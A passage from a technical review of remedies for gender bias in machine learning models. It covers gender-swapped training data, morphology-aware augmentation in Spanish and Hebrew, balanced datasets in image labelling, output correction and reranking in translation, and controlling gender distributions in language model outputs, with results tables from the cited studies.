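On a separate set of test sentences, all three changes together reduced the score gap between sentences that match stereotypes and those that contradict them from 27.2 to 2.1 points. The system's score rose 12.6 points on sentences that contradict stereotypes and fell 12.5 on those that match them. Its average stayed at 61.3 because the stereotypes it had stopped using were right only half the time.

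The embeddings were pretrained on other text, so swapping genders in the training collection did not affect them. Someone who balanced only that collection might have attributed the remaining 5.9-point gap to the learning procedure, when most of that gap came from the text used to train the embeddings.

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, swapped genders throughout a model's training text and added the swapped copies to the original, an experiment too expensive to repeat often on large models. They used a small model similar to BERT and about 100 million words of text, in which male words were twice as common as female ones. The swapped copies made the text about 59% longer. Because the extra length could itself change the results, they trained another model on the original text plus the same number of randomly chosen duplicate sentences. The duplicates only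 slightly reduced the model's preference for stereotyped sentences, while the swapped copies clearly limited it. The comparison is good evidence that gender balance mattered, although the test sentences also covered stereotypes about other groups.

De Vassimon Manela and colleagues compared the two kinds of remedy directly. Their output correction divides the probability of each pronoun by its probability in the same sentence with the job titles hidden. This reduced the overall preference for one gender but made job stereotypes worse. Further training on gender-swapped text reduced both problems, compared with further training on the original text.

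### Languages with grammatical gender

Swapping is harder in Spanish. To turn "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" (the German engineer is very skilled) into a sentence about a woman, one has to write "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta", which changes four of the six words. Hebrew verbs have to change as well. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, automated this in four steps:

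1. A program analyses the grammar of the sentence.
2. It changes the gender of one noun, such as "ingeniero".
3. A statistical model infers which other words have to change.
4. Another model produces the new forms.

The method produced the right form for 90% of words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, but most words don't need to change. It found only about 74% of the necessary changes in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew. For example, in "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and writer), it may change "ingeniero" but leave "escritor", because it has no information that both nouns describe the same person.

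Training on the converted sentences still reduced stereotyping by a factor of 2.5 on average across Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian, without making the models less grammatical. Zmigrod and colleagues measured stereotyping by comparing a language model's probabilities for masculine and feminine openings such as "El ingeniero bueno" and "La ingeniera buena" (the good engineer).

### Adding more sentences about women

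Choubey, Currey and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Gender Translation Accuracy with Filtered Self-Training*, avoided swapping by collecting real English sentences about women and men. They trained a translation system on existing translations, then used it to translate sentences whose gendered words were all feminine or all masculine. They discarded every translation that contained a word of the other grammatical gender, even a noun for a thing. Finally, they added equal numbers of feminine and masculine sentence pairs to the training data and trained a new system.

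The added feminine pairs numbered 428,000 for German, 184,000 for Russian, 150,000 for French, 81,000 for Italian and 29,000 for Hebrew. The table's middle column is a rough calculation from the researchers' counts and covers only sentences specific to one gender, which made up less than a tenth of the original data. The right-hand column shows accuracy on WinoMT, a test made up of sentences that state the person's gender.

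| Target language | Feminine share, before → after (%) | WinoMT accuracy, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| German | 13 → 41 | 75.5 → 85.4 |
| French | 23 → 27 | 66.2 → 71.0 |
| Hebrew | 28 → 46 | 47.5 → 48.6 |
| Italian | 28 → 49 | 38.8 → 50.0 |
| Russian | 17 → 46 | 34.1 → 39.0 |

Average accuracy rose from 52.4% to 58.8%, with no loss of general translation quality. Adding the same number of randomly chosen machine-translated sentences raised it only to 52.7%. Adding only the feminine pairs raised it to about 57%, but adding only the masculine pairs had almost no effect. The two sets of pairs had passed the same filters, so cleaner translations can't explain the difference. The systems made some of their mistakes because they had seen too few sentences about women.

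Balance was only one factor, however. The feminine share rose far more for Hebrew than for French, but Hebrew accuracy improved much less. Human evaluators saw large improvements in German and Italian but none in Russian, even though the automatic score for Russian had risen by nearly 5 points.

### When a skew survives balancing

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) found in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* that balancing the data did not reduce amplification in image labelling. They trained networks to label the objects in COCO pictures or the activities in imSitu pictures, but not to predict gender. A separate classifier then predicted the person's gender from the labels. The researchers compared how accurately it did this from the networks' labels and from human labels, after adding random errors to the human labels to make them only as accurate as the networks' labels. They repeated the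 test after removing pictures until women and men appeared about equally often with each label.

| Pictures | Gender guessed from human labels with errors (%) | Gender guessed from network output (%) | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 60.5 | 70.5 | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 52.9 | 63.2 | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 56.5 | 76.9 | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.2 | 74.8 | 21.6 |

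Wang and colleagues suggest that the networks relied on things in the pictures that nobody had labelled, like the hairnets in Tokas and colleagues' example. If children often appear in cooking pictures, and appear more often with women than with men across the whole collection, a network that treats children as a sign of cooking will predict cooking too often for women. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by labelling the children and balancing the data for them too.

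If that explanation is right, the remaining skew still starts in the data, and the fact that it persists after balancing does not make it algorithmic bias. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the classifier received the networks' raw scores but only yes-or-no labels from people. A network might score "handbag" at 20% for a picture of a woman and 5% for a picture of a man and label neither, but the classifier could still use the scores to infer gender.

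Gender-swapped text is less vulnerable to hidden features because a sentence about cooking with children appears once with a woman and once with a man. It remains vulnerable to gender clues that the swapping rules miss, such as first names or "beard".

Wang and colleagues also changed the training objective while keeping the same images. They trained a second network to predict gender from the first network's internal activations, and penalised the first network when those predictions were accurate. Amplification fell from 9.9 to 4.6 points on COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 on imSitu, while labelling F1 scores fell by about 1 and 2 points respectively. The same data can therefore produce quite different amounts of gender bias, depending on the objective.

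### Changing only the output

Zhao and colleagues' 2017 study of image labelling, which introduced the original measure of amplification, also proposed a correction that leaves the trained model alone. It works on a whole batch of pictures:

1. The software chooses the highest-scoring labels for each picture.
2. For each activity, it compares men's share of the predictions with their share in the training data.
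3. If the two differ by more than 5 percentage points, it slightly lowers the scores for the over-predicted gender in that activity.
4. It chooses the labels again and repeats the process for up to 100 rounds.

On the test pictures, Zhao and colleagues reduced mean amplification by 40.5% for activities (from 0.042 to 0.025) and by 47.5% for objects. Accuracy fell only from 24.14% to 24.01% for activities, and a similar measure for objects fell from 45.40% to 45.38%. But 102 of the 212 activities were still outside the margin, down from 149. Men's share of predicted cooks rose from 16% to 20%, still well below the 33% in the training data.

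The correction would also offset a skew the model had learned, so its success does not prove that the output step caused the amplification. Jia and colleagues later found that about a third of the amplification was present in the model's probabilities. The correction also changes only the gender counts. When Wang and colleagues applied it to COCO, their own measure of amplification rose slightly, from 12.9 to 13.2 points.

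Saunders, Sallis and Byrne's 2021 study did something similar for translation, without changing the translation model. After an ordinary beam search, a second search considers only versions of the best translation that differ in gender, such as "el médico" and "la médica" for "the doctor". A reranking program then uses a separate language model to identify the person the English pronoun refers to. It picks the candidate in which that person's gender matches the pronoun, and uses the translation model's probabilities to break ties. The table shows accuracy on WinoMT.

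| Output method | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, 4 candidates | 60.1 | 47.8 | 47.5 |
| Wider choice of genders only | 59.1 | 48.3 | 47.4 |
| Reranking only | 65.9 | 52.6 | 51.3 |
| Both | 76.4 | 53.9 | 53.6 |
| Both, 20 candidates | 81.8 | 63.5 | 62.8 |

The gains are large, with almost no effect on general translation quality. But the second row suggests that the search was not the main problem, because even with more versions to choose from, the translation model still gave the highest probability to the wrong gender about as often as before. The reranking program corrected these mistakes with information from another model. So changing only how the output was chosen worked, even though much of the fault was in the learned probabilities.

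Saunders and colleagues also tested reranking on systems that had been further trained on sentences about professions. With 20 candidates, reranking raised accuracy from 79.6% to 83.6% in German, from 62.1% to 73.9% in Spanish and from 52.8% to 62.9% in Hebrew. These results were all higher than with reranking alone, though only slightly in Hebrew.

### Remedies for language models

Filtering a large language model's training text to make it less toxic can also make its treatment of women and men less equal. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested seven filters that developers use to remove harmful text and found that they had a systematic negative effect on women.

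Adding text from a language without grammatical gender does not necessarily reduce gender bias either. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) compared Llama 2 with Latxa, a version further trained on Basque. Latxa often recommended jobs such as waitress or cleaner for feminine pronouns and manager or engineer for masculine ones, while Llama 2's recommendations were more balanced. The researchers had expected Latxa to have weaker gender associations. However, Basque writers can still describe nurses as women, and Latxa had already learned from Llama 2's mostly English text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of Basque text.

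The easiest remedy is to ask for the desired proportions in the prompt. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, using four small Qwen and Llama models and British and American occupations. In 11 of 16 comparisons, the gender shares were further from the target when the prompt stated it than when it did not. One likely reason is that a model writes each answer with no record of the others, so it would have to turn an instruction such as "90% male" into a random choice. Jang and colleagues found that chatbots do this poorly.

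Jiang and colleagues instead trained the models to begin each answer with a special token for one gender, generated with the target probability, and then write an answer to match. When the target was an even split between women and men in American occupations, the largest Qwen model's average error fell from 31 to 6 percentage points on prompts that asked directly for a gender. In stories about a day at work, however, the error stayed at 38 points.

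### Which output is correct?

Like Shah and colleagues, Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, let the developer choose the target distribution for a remedy. The Llama and Qwen models they tested showed no bias when measured against an even split, but notable bias when measured against American workforce figures. Further training towards the workforce figures reduced that bias by 50–62% in two of the Llama models.

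In the United States, for example, 21% of software developers are women, according to Jiang and colleagues. Suppose that 12% of the developers in a model's training text are women, and that the model has to translate 100 sentences about real American developers, none of which gives any clue to the developer's gender. In the right-hand column, the model chooses pronouns at random in the target proportions.

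| Target | Translations with "she" | Translations with the wrong gender |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 12 | 28 |
| Workforce | 21 | 33 |
| Even split | 50 | 50 |
| No stated gender | 0 | 0 |

Always writing "he" would get only 21 wrong, all of them women. Matching the training text is a good test for amplification but hard to defend as a goal, because it preserves any skew in the text. Workforce figures suit a simulation of the American labour market, though they vary by country and decade. An even split makes more sense for fictional developers.

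If the source doesn't state a real person's gender, the safest choice is a translation that doesn't state it either. Systems rarely do this on their own. *ConGA* (2026) found that two language models mostly used masculine forms in such cases. Offering both a feminine and a masculine translation also avoids guessing, but it works better for a single sentence than for a long document that mentions many people.

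Models need suitable training examples to produce neutral wording. *Translate With Care* (2025) contains sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. One Azerbaijani example introduces Pauline and Atif, then describes one of them using the genderless pronoun "o". The reference translation is "One is compassionate and kind", and a translation model fine-tuned on this data produced the same sentence. Reranking candidate translations could also help. Saunders and colleagues added one German translation with placeholders for new gender-neutral forms to 20 masculine ones, and their program picked it out for 92% of 1,826 sentences. But they had to insert the placeholders themselves, because a reranking program can only choose a neutral form if the candidates include one.
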